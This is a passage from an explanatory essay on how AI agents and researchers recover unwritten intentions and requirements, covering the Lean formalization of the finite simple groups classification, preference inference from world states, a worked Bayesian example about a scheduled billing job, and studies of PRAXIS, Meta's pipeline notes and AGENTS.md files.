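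Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The agents rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean version is about 43.1 million lines long, or nearly 2,900 lines for each page of the original. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains that this version follows the original proof and that the agents began with a blueprint. According to Huxiu, the system divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

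The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. Axiom also counted 34 places, more important than these, where the published proof needed a correction or a different argument.

The missing hypotheses are closely related to unwritten constraints. A hypothesis is a condition a theorem needs in order to be true, such as a certain number being odd. An author might leave one out by mistake, or because every specialist at the time would have assumed it. An agent that follows the text literally will then get stuck, because Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement. It has to work out which condition is missing and add it, and Lean can then confirm that the proof works.

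That still doesn't establish which condition the author had in mind. Several conditions might repair the same theorem, and Lean accepts any of them as long as the rest of the proof is still valid. This hardly matters in mathematics, because readers want to know whether the theorem is true. An organization that finds an exception missing from one of its rules has more reason to care which exception people had been assuming.

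The most serious problem was in a 1986 paper by the mathematician Walter, which argued for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. His argument needed a certain collection of groups to be closed, meaning that an operation in the proof would never lead outside the collection. The collection was not closed, and PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements, was a counterexample. The people at Axiom repaired the argument with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had spent much of their careers on the classification. They used a theory that Solomon had published in 1976 and proved a new theorem.

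Other mathematicians had relied on the Unbalanced Group Theorem for 40 years, and it turned out to be true even though a published argument for it was faulty. This suggests that the specialists' confidence rested on more than the written steps. They knew how the parts of the subject fitted together and would probably have expected a false theorem to cause problems elsewhere in it. But they had also missed a mistake that a computer check exposed, so their judgment was less reliable about the details of the argument than about the result.

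It also means that Axiom did not work from the papers alone. When the written argument failed at its weakest point, two of the people who understood the subject best were still available to help. Nobody knows whether the agents would have found a repair without them, or how long it would have taken.

Lean cannot confirm that the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians meant. If somebody had defined one of the families too broadly, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of a weaker theorem. People have to compare the final statement and its definitions with the theorem they know. This takes far less reading than checking 43.1 million lines, and specialists agree on how the theorem should be stated. Few requests inside an organization have such a precise and widely shared meaning.

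### What a match or a proof leaves out

The agents that rebuilt the proof, and those that matched game functions, could check after each small step whether they had succeeded. The staff who restarted Fogbank got slower and less informative results, and group B had to wait for group A's opinion. This probably explains much of the difference in speed, along with agents' ability to work on many functions or lemmas at once. But these checks do not cover everything that programmers and mathematicians want from a piece of work.

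One thing machine code usually lacks is the names the developers used. Suppose a game's code adds ten to a number whenever the player picks up a certain object. The code runs the same way whether the number is a score, an amount of money or the player's health. Sometimes the developers left names in the finished game or in debugging files, and Encounter considers the newest models much better at using them. Otherwise somebody has to guess what the number means from how the game behaves. *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* (Willison, 2025) quotes Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games. Lewis thinks good code should match the original machine code when compiled and also look like something a developer of that era "would plausibly have written."

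The check will pass even if a plausible name is wrong. An agent that later reads the rebuilt code may treat an invented name or comment as evidence of what the original developers intended, just as Heumann's reviewing agent trusted the other agents' comments. People who rebuild old programs could reduce this risk by marking which names are original and which are guesses.

Reasons are harder to recover than names. A matching function shows the exact height of a character's jump, but not whether the designers chose that height to make a level difficult or to hide a flaw in the animation. Similarly, Lean confirms that each step of the classification follows, but doesn't record why mathematicians chose that route. Many of the reasons for the classification's route survive elsewhere. In a published 1954 lecture, Richard Brauer explained why simple groups should be studied through their elements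 of order two, transformations that cancel out when applied twice. Much of the proof grew from that idea. Few commercial programs have a similar published explanation of their basic strategy.

The checks also don't distinguish accidents from intentions. A byte-for-byte copy has to include the original bugs, which some players want and a museum would want to keep. Koebler notes that speedrunners decompile games partly to find glitches that let them finish faster. For a bank, copying everything can be a problem. If its old program always rounds interest down, a copy must do the same to pass. The rule may come from a regulation, a promise to customers, or a programmer who gave it no thought. The bank can run the copy for years without knowing which, but it will need to know if somebody proposes to change the rounding.

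Asking for a change would also be the best test of whether agents had recovered what Naur called the theory of a program. Someone could give agents a finished program and its documentation, ask for a new feature, and have the original programmers judge the design without knowing who proposed it. Group A reviewed group B's proposals in a similar way, but its members knew whose proposals they were reading. The game projects and the formalized proof are strong evidence that agents can reproduce finished work. Because they did not include such a test, they are much weaker evidence that agents know how the makers would have wanted to extend it.

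## Inferring what people wanted from how they left things

Finished work rarely records its makers' reasons, but it can show what they took care to avoid. Suppose Alice has lived for months in a room with a fragile vase in the middle of the floor. She tells a new robot to go to the purple door and forgets to mention the vase, as people easily do when things are already the way they want them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) argues that the robot can still infer that it should go around the vase, because Alice would probably have knocked it over by now if she didn't care about it.

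### From the vase to a formula

The robot compares several guesses about what Alice wants. For each guess, it calculates how likely a person with those preferences would have been to leave the room as it is now. Alice could have moved around the room in many ways and still left it like this, so the robot adds up the probabilities of all of them:

P(θ | s₀) ∝ P(θ) × Σ P(τ | θ)

Here θ is a possible preference, s₀ is today's state, and the sum covers every history τ that ends in s₀. The probability of a preference given today's state is proportional to its prior probability times the total probability of those histories under that preference.

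Suppose an indifferent person has a 10% chance of breaking the vase each day, and a careful person has a 0.1% chance. The chance that the vase is intact after 30 days is about 4% with the indifferent person and 97% with the careful one. If a robot initially assigns a 50% probability to Alice being careful and then finds the vase intact after 30 days, it should raise that probability to about 96%.

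The method relies on several assumptions. The robot must know how the room works, or it can't tell what Alice could have changed. Programmers must list in advance the features she might care about, such as the number of broken vases. The robot also needs an estimate of how long she has been there. The method assumes that one person shaped the room and that she is noisily rational. This means she nearly always takes an option that is much better than the others but chooses almost at random between options that are about equally good. Shah and colleagues called some of these assumptions unrealistic and offered the work as a proof of concept.

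### Five small worlds

They tested the method in five small simulated grid worlds. In the first, the robot reached the purple door without breaking the vase. The second added a toy train that ran around a track, and the robot avoided stepping on it. A simpler rule, which penalized any change to the room, instead made the robot break the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place.

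In the third environment, the robot had no instructions, but it saw two apples in a basket near apple trees and began harvesting. In the fourth, the train needed fresh batteries, and one of the two spares was gone. The robot delivered the remaining spare to keep the train running, even when its instructions mentioned only the door. Methods that penalized side effects failed that version of the task because they treated using up a battery as damage.

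The robot wrongly concluded that Alice disliked batteries, because someone who wants to get rid of batteries leaves almost the same scene behind as someone who wants a running train. The mistake did no harm in the experiment, but the robot might have thrown batteries away in a world without a train.

The fifth world showed a more serious limit. The vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival gave no evidence of her preferences, and the robot broke it. The robot did avoid the vase when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then also considered routes on which she could have broken it. Old code has the same problem. If nobody has had a reason to touch a function for six years, it may be essential or forgotten.

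The results also depended on how long the robot assumed Alice had been there. If it overestimated, it still learned what to avoid but became worse at finding tasks to do. For example, if it thought Alice had picked only two apples over a long stay, it would infer that she didn't want apples very much.

The method also misses anything people want but never had to work for. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. Similarly, a program may depend on a fast network that nobody on the team arranged, so nothing in the team's work would show that the network matters.

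### From grids to kitchens

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as one of many kinds of human choice that a robot can learn from. In the paper's example, a robot sees a pristine carpet beside a paved path and can infer that people have deliberately kept off the carpet.

Adding up every possible history works only in tiny worlds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues instead trained a model to work backwards from the present and sample plausible pasts, in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021). Given a single snapshot of a simulated animal balancing on its front leg, including the position and speed of each joint, their program learned to balance in much the same way, though it sometimes fell over.

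For running, a much simpler method, which rewarded the program for staying close to the observed snapshots, was often as good or better. With ten snapshots of an animal running backwards, it earned 96% of the original score, against 59% for the full method. But it failed at balancing. So reconstructing the past helps only when the present state doesn't already reveal the goal. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) considered pasts of every length, so the program no longer had to assume how long the person had been acting.

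People seem to reason in a similar way. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 people simple floor plans with a pile of cookie crumbs and asked where the person who dropped them had been going and which door they had used. A model that summed over possible routes, much like the formula above, closely matched the average answers (correlation 0.94). However, participants were told that the person had walked directly to one goal, so they didn't have to make the most important assumption themselves.

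*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can infer 290 household preferences, such as washing fruit before cutting it. A model sees three examples of a simulated person's behavior and then gets a vague instruction in a new setting. In the version published in 2026, GPT-5.5 named the right preference 85% of the time with the examples and 50% without them. Common sense was often enough to infer where things go (82% without examples), but it hardly helped with the order in which someone likes to do things (19% without examples, 78% with them).

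GPT-5.5's plans for tasks of the first kind were almost perfect once the researchers told it the preference, so its main difficulty there was working out what the person wanted. It had unusually good evidence, because it read exact logs of every action. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to watch video, named only 58% of the preferences. A coding agent's situation is closer to GPT-5.5's, since a repository's history is already text, but the agent has to find the relevant parts itself.

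Real people are less consistent than simulated ones. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), Ramachandruni and Chernova asked 72 people to arrange household objects on virtual shelves. Their best method, using a 2023 version of GPT-4, put 59% of new objects where the person had put them. One stray object, such as a mug in the fridge, could mislead it. The 59% probably understates the method's usefulness, because people often accept more than one place for an object, and some human raters couldn't tell what the person preferred either.

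An agent may correctly guess where something goes without knowing why. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) distinguishes four reasons: the object fits there, people use it often, it belongs with other things used for the same task, or people would expect to find it there. All four could explain why mugs are kept beside a kettle. In a new kitchen where the kettle is on a high shelf, the mugs would go in different places depending on the reason.

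An agent also has to look for the evidence. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models simple requests in simulated settings that contained clues to unstated requirements. A request to delete old documents, for example, implicitly excludes active projects and files with no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one leading model had failed, so the score doesn't show how often agents miss what ordinary users leave out. Newer models may do better.

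### A job that runs at 03:00

Unlike Alice's room, a repository often records what people did as well as how they left things. Suppose a coding agent is tidying a company's schedule and finds a billing job that runs every night at 03:00. Moving it would save a little money, but the agent doesn't know whether the time matters or somebody just picked it. The numbers below are invented to show how the reasoning works.

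The agent starts with a probability of 0.3 that the time matters. The job has stayed at 03:00 through 40 releases. That would happen with probability 0.95 if the time mattered and 0.6 if it were arbitrary, since people rarely change a schedule without a reason. The new probability is:

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.40

The agent then finds that someone later moved the job and moved it back within a day. Suppose the chance of this is 0.2 if the time matters and 0.01 if it doesn't:

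0.404 × 0.2 / (0.404 × 0.2 + 0.596 × 0.01) ≈ 0.93

The agent can learn far more from one reversal than from 40 releases in which the setting stayed the same. A setting that nobody tried to change would probably have survived whether or not anyone cared about it, like the vase in the far corner. An agent that read only the current file would have missed the reversal.

The agent's best choice also depends on the stakes. Suppose a harmless move gains 5, a harmful one loses 100, and asking someone loses 1. Assume for now that the person asked knows the answer. The table shows the expected value of each option.

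| Option | Probability 0.40 that the time matters | Probability 0.93 that the time matters |
|---|---|---|
| Move the job | 0.60 × 5 − 0.40 × 100 = −37 | 0.07 × 5 − 0.93 × 100 = −92.65 |
| Ask, and move it only if that is harmless | 0.60 × 5 − 1 = 2 | 0.07 × 5 − 1 = −0.65 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |

If the probability that the job's time is not arbitrary is 0.40, the agent should ask. At 0.93 it should leave the job alone, because the answer would rarely let it make the change. With these stakes, asking is best when the probability is between 0.01 and 0.80, so the agent should move the job without asking only if it is more than 99% sure that the time is arbitrary. If the move were worth more than about 15, for example because a customer needed it, asking would be worthwhile even at 0.93.

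The result is sensitive to the guesses. The person who moved the job might have made several other changes at the same time, then undone them all when one failed. If such accidents raise the chance of a reversal from 0.01 to 0.05 when the job's time is arbitrary, the probability that the time matters falls to 0.73, and the agent should ask after all.

The value of asking also depends on whom the agent asks. If the time does matter, a colleague who doesn't know this might tell the agent to go ahead. At 0.40, leaving the job alone is better than asking if this would happen in more than about one in 20 such cases. This is a real risk with unrecognized knowledge, such as the short lead in the laser, because the people who know the system best may sincerely say a detail doesn't matter.

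Even a probability of 0.93 doesn't tell the agent what the team intended. The job may have to start after a backup that ends at 02:30, or finish before a bank collects a file at 04:00. Running it at 03:30 might be fine if it only has to follow the backup, but it might finish too late for the bank's collection.

### The same behavior fits many goals

The calculation assumes that people usually undo a change because it caused trouble. This assumption is reasonable, but the agent can't learn it just by watching what people do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this point.

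They describe a person by a goal and a decision procedure that turns the goal into actions. The procedure includes all the person's habits, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both the goal and the procedure. For any behavior and any goal, some decision procedure would turn that goal into that behavior. The table gives three pairs of goal and procedure that would each produce exactly what the billing team did.

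| The team's goal | How the team decides | What would serve the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None: every outcome is worth zero | It acts from fixed habit, whatever its goal | Anything |
| To take exactly the actions it took: each is worth 1 and any other is worth 0 | It always picks the action with the highest immediate value | Copying the team exactly |
| To avoid exactly the actions it took: each is worth −1 and any other is worth 0 | It always picks the action with the lowest immediate value | Doing anything the team didn't do |

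More observation would not help. In the proof, the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and all three pairs still predict that behavior perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an observer can't rule out these explanations, silly as they seem, by preferring simpler ones. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that reproduces the team's behavior contains enough information to write that behavior down, so it can't be much simpler than the behavior itself. Each pair in the table consists of the behavior plus a few lines of code, so it is almost as simple as any explanation can be.

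The sensible explanation is that the team wants correct invoices and sometimes makes mistakes. It is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it. They do show that reversing both halves of the sensible explanation gives another of about the same length, in which the team wants wrong invoices and is consistently bad at getting them. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is very short.

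The extreme cases are not much of a practical worry, since no manager believes that the billing team wants wrong invoices. Cases where a preference and a failing look alike are harder. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that assumed Bob was nearly rational might conclude that he likes the mess. Similarly, many programs contain the same code copied into ten places, and an agent could mistake this for the team's style when the developers have been meaning to fix it for years.

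Inverse reinforcement learning is the general task of inferring goals from behavior. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), even an observer who knows how someone makes decisions usually can't narrow the goal down to one, as the robot's mistake about batteries illustrates. The paper also works out exactly how far a person can depart from several standard models of behavior before the inferences go wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether the inferred goal stays close to the true one when the model of behavior is mistaken.

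### Shared assumptions, language and questions

People infer one another's goals all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. An agent with the same assumptions could rule out the three pairs in the table at once.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes programs that allow for false beliefs and inconsistency when they infer what someone wants. Their conclusions were closer to human judges' conclusions than those produced by the simple rule that people value most what they choose most often. But the experiments used the judges' conclusions as the standard of accuracy, so they show that the programs agreed with people, not necessarily that the programs were right about what someone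 wanted.

Alternatively, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model on cases where the goal is known, then applies it to new behavior. A software company could try this with past changes whose reasons somebody wrote down. It would work best if the undocumented changes had similar reasons, but they may not, because people may be more likely to explain unusual decisions.

Language models probably pick up many human assumptions from text, because people constantly write about why others did things. GPT-5.5's success at guessing, without any examples, where people keep things fits this. But human assumptions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Two engineering teams may disagree just as much about whether a slow release process is careful or broken.

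Written comments can also resolve ambiguity about why someone did something. If a comment next to the job reads "must finish before the bank collects at 04:00", the agent learns both the rule and the reason for it. Writing a comment is itself an action, so the agent still has to assume that people mostly mean what they write. That assumption is much safer than most guesses about why someone moved a job, although the comment may be out of date.

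Agents can also put the preferences they infer into words. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 do this before making a plan, its errors on the simpler tasks fell by about 60%. Stating the guess also helps in an office, because a colleague can correct "I think this job has to run after the backup" much more easily than a finished change.

Shah and colleagues suggested that a robot could tell Alice when her instructions seemed to conflict with how she had left the room, and ask what she wanted. A later section covers measurements of whether current agents ask at the right moments.

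### Whose intention?

Organizations have many members who want different things. Suppose the operations team wanted the billing job to run at 01:00, when the servers are idle, and finance wanted 05:00, to include late payments. They settled on 03:00, which was neither team's first choice, though both want the agreement to hold. An agent that treats the company as one person would wrongly infer that 03:00 was the company's first choice.

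In this story, the reversal could also be evidence of a quarrel rather than a technical requirement, if finance moved the job and operations moved it back. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one person produced the state, whereas in reality many people act at once and constrain each other. They expect that handling this will require new algorithms.

Comparing several people can help separate a shared rule from a personal preference. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) uses the example of a diner who carries a tray to the far end of a cafeteria to return it. She may be following a norm, or she may just want to. A norm becomes more likely if other diners with different plans do the same, and less likely if the next one leaves a tray on the table. Shah and colleagues propose a similar division between each person's tasks and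 the background conditions everyone respects, such as not breaking vases.

A precaution that five developers take in unrelated parts of a program is probably a team rule, while one that appears only in Maria's files is probably her habit. But the five cases count as separate evidence only if the developers acted independently. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews experiments in which people treated two identical designs as stronger evidence of copying when the design was inefficient. Two people are less likely to independently invent the same awkward solution than the same good one. If the five developers share an odd workaround, they may all have copied it from one person who needed it once.

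Traces also overrepresent people who can make changes. The customer who gets her invoice too late and the support worker who handles her complaint can't edit the schedule, so the repository contains no sign of what they want. Former employees, though, may still be well represented. The colleague who moved the job back might have been accommodating a bank that the company stopped using years ago.

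Sometimes an agent can see what everyone wants and still not know what to do. Suppose a company requires two people to approve every change to the billing system, but most developers approve their own changes when they are in a hurry. Their behavior suggests that the rule is optional, but the head of security thinks it is binding. More data about the developers won't settle whether the agent may skip the second approval, because the disagreement is over who has the authority to decide. The agent can describe the conflict and ask, but it has to ask someone who is entitled to answer for the company, since a hurried developer would probably tell it to go ahead.

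## Extracting a codebase's unwritten rules: PRAXIS and Meta

An agent can't ask about a rule it doesn't suspect exists, even when the right person is available. Two projects from 2026 tried to extract such rules from existing code instead. Xue Jiang and colleagues at Peking University and two other universities described *PRAXIS*, a method in which an agent practices by rewriting a project's existing functions. In April, Meta (2026) reported sending agents through one of its data pipelines to record what its engineers knew but had never written down.

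### Two agreements that nobody had stated

The main example in *PRAXIS* is a program that answers questions about a collection of documents. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same with the user's question. It then finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and gives those passages to a language model, which writes the answer.

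An agent had to write the function that sets all this up. The researchers gave it the source code of everything the function depended on. The agent's version ran without errors but failed every test, because it broke two unstated agreements:

1. Another part of the program put each question into a standard text template before converting it into numbers. Passages had to go into the same template, or the program could not compare them properly with the questions. The agent converted the plain passages.
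2. Several other parts of the program found the language model by looking it up in a shared router, so the function had to register the model there. The agent connected the model directly to the search engine. That worked for the search engine, but the other parts would have silently used a default model.

The agent's record of its work shows no sign that it noticed either gap. This resembles mismatched salience, except that the agent had no expert to question.

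The researchers describe such agreements as tacit knowledge that exists only in developers' minds, but that can't be quite right. The existing code put questions into the template and looked up the model in the router, so a patient reader could have worked out both agreements from it. In Shaw's terms they were implicit rather than tacit, which is why a method that learns only from code had a chance of finding them.

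### Giving the agent more to read

The task comes from the benchmark in *KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), where agents write 131 functions in 25 real projects built mostly on software frameworks created since March 2024. To make the task descriptions complete, the researchers had an agent attempt each task to find ambiguities, then revised the description until human reviewers considered it clear. An agent's attempt won't reveal a gap that the agent doesn't suspect, and the description in the example still left out the template and the router.

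Language models working alone solved fewer than 10% of the tasks. Their most common mistakes included calling functions that the framework didn't have and breaking its rules about data. The best agent in the original tests, Claude Code with a 2025 model, solved an average of 34.2% of the tasks across four subject areas, or about 28% if every task counts equally.

Before building PRAXIS, its developers tested whether giving an agent more to read would be enough. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, solved 19.1% of the tasks using the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. Supplying the source code of everything each function depended on raised the success rate to about 23%, a relative gain of 19.9%. The developers then had the agent explore the project and summarize what it had learned about that code. Adding these summaries raised the rate to about 24%, a further relative gain of only 4.8%.

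The researchers concluded that the agent lacked knowledge it could not get by reading. The experiment supports this less firmly than they suggest, because a weak programmer with perfect knowledge of the project would also have failed many of the tasks. Only the researchers' own interpretation of the failures distinguishes the two explanations. The agent may also have received the wrong code. In the example, the best evidence of the router agreement was in the code that would later look up the model, and the function didn't depend on that code.

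### Practicing on finished code

PRAXIS has the agent write code in the project, see what goes wrong and try again. It works as follows:

1. A program maps which functions call one another or use one another's data. This map is the dependency graph.
2. PRAXIS selects functions for practice. It prefers those that contain rules specific to the project, those that many other functions call, and those that call many others.
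3. A language model writes a description of each function and a set of test inputs. PRAXIS keeps the function only if the inputs exercise more than 80% of its lines.
4. PRAXIS deletes the body of the function, and the agent writes a new one.
5. PRAXIS runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and shows the agent any differences in output. The agent has up to three rounds to remove them. If it still fails, it sees the original code.
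6. The agent records lessons from the differences. Each lesson consists of a rule, the situation in which it applies, the evidence for it, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.
7. PRAXIS attaches each lesson to the function on the dependency graph, and to connected functions if a language model considers it relevant to them.
8. When an agent later searches, opens or edits that code, PRAXIS adds the lessons to what the agent sees, provided their confidence is at least 0.7.

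The last step means the agent doesn't have to know what it is missing. In the example, a lesson about registering the model could appear as soon as the agent opened the router's code.

Like an apprentice, the agent is corrected on its own mistakes, but the corrections come from old code rather than a colleague. The researchers kept the practice functions separate from the benchmark functions and hid the latter's original code beforehand.

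PRAXIS's confidence scores can be too high when it merges two equivalent lessons. It calculates the merged lesson's confidence as 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the original scores. Two lessons with a confidence of 0.6 would each be too uncertain to show to an agent, but the merged lesson would have a confidence of 0.84. This increase is reasonable if the lessons are independent evidence, but the confidence should hardly rise if a programmer copied one function from the other or the same model misread both in the same way.

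### How much practice added

The table shows how PRAXIS changed the results on the 131 tasks.

| Agent and language model | Solved without PRAXIS | Solved with PRAXIS | Additional tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 42.8% | 35 |
| OpenHands with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 32.1% | 17 |
| SWE-Agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 35.1% | 12 |
| OpenHands with Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 27.5% | 2 |

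To isolate the effect of practice, *PRAXIS* also tested a version that extracted its lessons directly from the source code. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenHands, this version solved 27.5% of the tasks, compared with 32.1% for the full method. The paper presents this gap as confirmation that analyzing source code cannot recover tacit knowledge.

The task counts suggest a milder conclusion. OpenHands solved 25 tasks without lessons, 36 with lessons from reading, and 42 with lessons from practice, so it got most of the improvement without practicing. The six-task difference between reading and practice is also small, and the significance test covered the average share of tests passed, not the number of tasks solved.

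How the agent received the lessons probably mattered too. The success rate fell to 28.2% when the agent had to retrieve them by searching for similar text, rather than seeing them as it opened the relevant code. This may help explain why the summaries in the first experiment had so little effect.

The researchers suggest that PRAXIS helps most when a model is strong in general but knows little about the subject. That could explain why GPT-5.5 gained so much, but its score without PRAXIS was oddly low. It passed an average of 28% of each task's tests, against 45% for DeepSeek-V3.2, so some of its improvement may have come from fixing another problem, such as a poor fit with OpenHands. Qwen3.6-Plus solved only two more tasks with PRAXIS, although the average share of tests it passed rose from 46% to 51%.

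The researchers also applied the method to bug fixes in six scientific programs, where the success rate rose from 27.2% to 31.2%. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the method isn't tailored to one benchmark.

Two volunteer engineers examined 75 of the lessons. They classified about 35% as business rules and most of the rest as ways of using particular functions, assumptions about inputs and outputs, or conventions for handling errors. On a five-point scale, their ratings averaged 4.28 for truthfulness, 4.24 for identifying when the rule applied, and 3.62 for how well they could trace the evidence. The lessons were therefore mostly accurate descriptions of the code, but an engineer who hadn't built a project could not have judged whether its developers intended that behavior.

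### Existing code as the answer key

Suppose a shop's program treats a missing price as zero because a programmer forgot about that case. During practice, an agent writes a version that reports an error instead. PRAXIS shows the agent how its version's output differs from the original's, and the agent changes its version to match. It then records that missing prices count as zero in this project. PRAXIS may attach this lesson to neighboring functions, and later agents could repeat the mistake in new code.

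The scores would not reveal the problem. Where a project had no tests for a function, Jiang and colleagues ran the original code to get the expected outputs, so an agent can pass by reproducing a mistake in that code and fail by correcting it. The engineers who rated the lessons might reasonably have called this one truthful too, since it accurately describes what the program does.

Existing code is still good evidence of what a team wants, because people usually fix behavior that causes them trouble. Preserving a mistake is sometimes right, as Binns found when other teams came to depend on the quirks of his component. But somebody has to decide whether that applies to missing prices, and comparing outputs counts every difference as the agent's error.

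PRAXIS also has no place to record why a rule exists. A lesson might be that passages must go into the template before the program converts them. If the team later changed the conversion model, an agent would need to know whether the template improved searches in general or only suited the old model. It couldn't learn this from the practice outputs, which would be the same in both cases.

### Meta's data pipeline

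The pipeline Meta describes had more than 4,100 files across four repositories and three programming languages. Adding a single data field required matching changes in six subsystems. Coding agents spent a long time exploring and often produced code that compiled but was subtly wrong.

Meta had agents study the code in advance. Two agents mapped it, and 11 more read every file and answered five questions about each module: what it configures, how people usually change it, which non-obvious patterns cause failures, which other modules it depends on, and what knowledge is "buried in code comments." Other agents turned the answers into notes, then reviewed and corrected them. The session involved more than 50 specialized tasks and produced 59 files, each 25 to 35 lines long. Automated jobs check the notes every few weeks, because Meta considers outdated notes worse than none.

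The agents found more than 50 patterns that an engineer could easily miss. For example, two configuration modes used different field names for the same operation, and swapping them produced wrong output without an error message. One stage of the pipeline gave a field a temporary name that a later stage changed. Dozens of values were labeled "deprecated," which normally means programmers should stop using them, but they had to stay in the code because removing them would break compatibility with existing data.

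That last example includes a reason as well as a rule. Agents can sometimes recover technical reasons because they can read the code that would break. They are less likely to find a business reason, such as a promise to a customer.

At least part of what Meta found must have been written down already, since Meta says the deepest findings came from the question about code comments. That contradicts its claim that "none of this had been written down before." Gathering scattered comments into short notes is still useful, because an agent may never open the file that contains the right one. But it is weaker evidence that agents can recover what exists only in engineers' heads.

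In preliminary tests on six tasks, agents with the notes made about 40% fewer tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a search). Meta also says that getting guidance on complex work now takes about 30 minutes, down from about two days of research and consultation. The notes' scores rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5 over three rounds of review by critic agents, and every file path in the notes was real.

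None of these figures shows how often the agents' changes were correct. An agent that trusts a mistaken note will also make fewer tool calls. The reviewing agents could compare the notes with the code, but an engineer who had worked on the pipeline for years would have been a better judge of whether the notes included the important rules. In a similar project at Yahoo, 67 engineers estimated that 87 guides for agents saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week, according to *Knowledge Activation*. That estimate doesn't measure correctness either.

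### Do instruction files help?

Meta's notes are a kind of instruction file, like the guidance files that Anthropic recommends. More than 60,000 public repositories include one called AGENTS.md. Researchers tested these files several times in 2026, and some of their results appear to conflict, partly because the studies measured different things.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had OpenAI's Codex agent redo 124 small pull requests with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell by 29% and the median amount of text the agent generated by 17%. Like Meta, they measured effort. They checked 50 of the results to make sure the agent had made real attempts, but did not fully evaluate whether its changes were correct.

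*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) did measure correctness. It tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known ones. Instruction files written by AI lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second. Files from the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the AI's. The AI's files increased costs by 20% or more, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

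The agents had not ignored the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. But descriptions of how a project was organized did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include in these files only what agents can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions.

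*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. The study had only 17 tasks, so it would have missed even a 30-point improvement more than 40% of the time. Khatri then examined the attempts that nearly succeeded and concluded that the agents lacked programming skill, not knowledge of the project.

That diagnosis is almost the opposite of the one in *PRAXIS*, but the two sets of failures may be more alike than their labels suggest. In one of Khatri's cases, a program had to renew its login credentials before they expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a failure and then tried again. Khatri treats this as a poor design choice, though it could also be a requirement that nobody had made clear. One test would be whether a skilled programmer new to the project would have known to renew the credentials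 early.

These experiments also gave instruction files little opportunity to supply unwritten requirements. Gloaguen and colleagues found that many tasks from the lesser-known projects were too vague to test, so they had an AI write detailed descriptions after showing it the finished changes. This made the tests fairer, but the descriptions supplied details that an instruction file might otherwise have provided. The tests also checked how the code behaved, so an agent could break a team's conventions and still pass.

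Meta argues that the discouraging results don't apply to its own pipeline, which is private, because they come from public projects such as Django that models already know from training. This is plausible, but the AI-written files didn't help on the lesser-known projects either. Those projects were all public too, so the effect on private code is still unknown.

How people produce an instruction file may matter more. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, had a small language model invent bugs for a project, try to fix them, judge its own attempts, and revise the instructions based on its failures. An agent using the same model then solved 33.0% of a set of real tasks with the revised instructions, 28.3% with the original ones, and 25.5% with none. The projects included Django, so such files can help even when a project is familiar.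 The agent improved because it reached the right file and submitted a usable patch more often. The share of those patches that were correct hardly changed.

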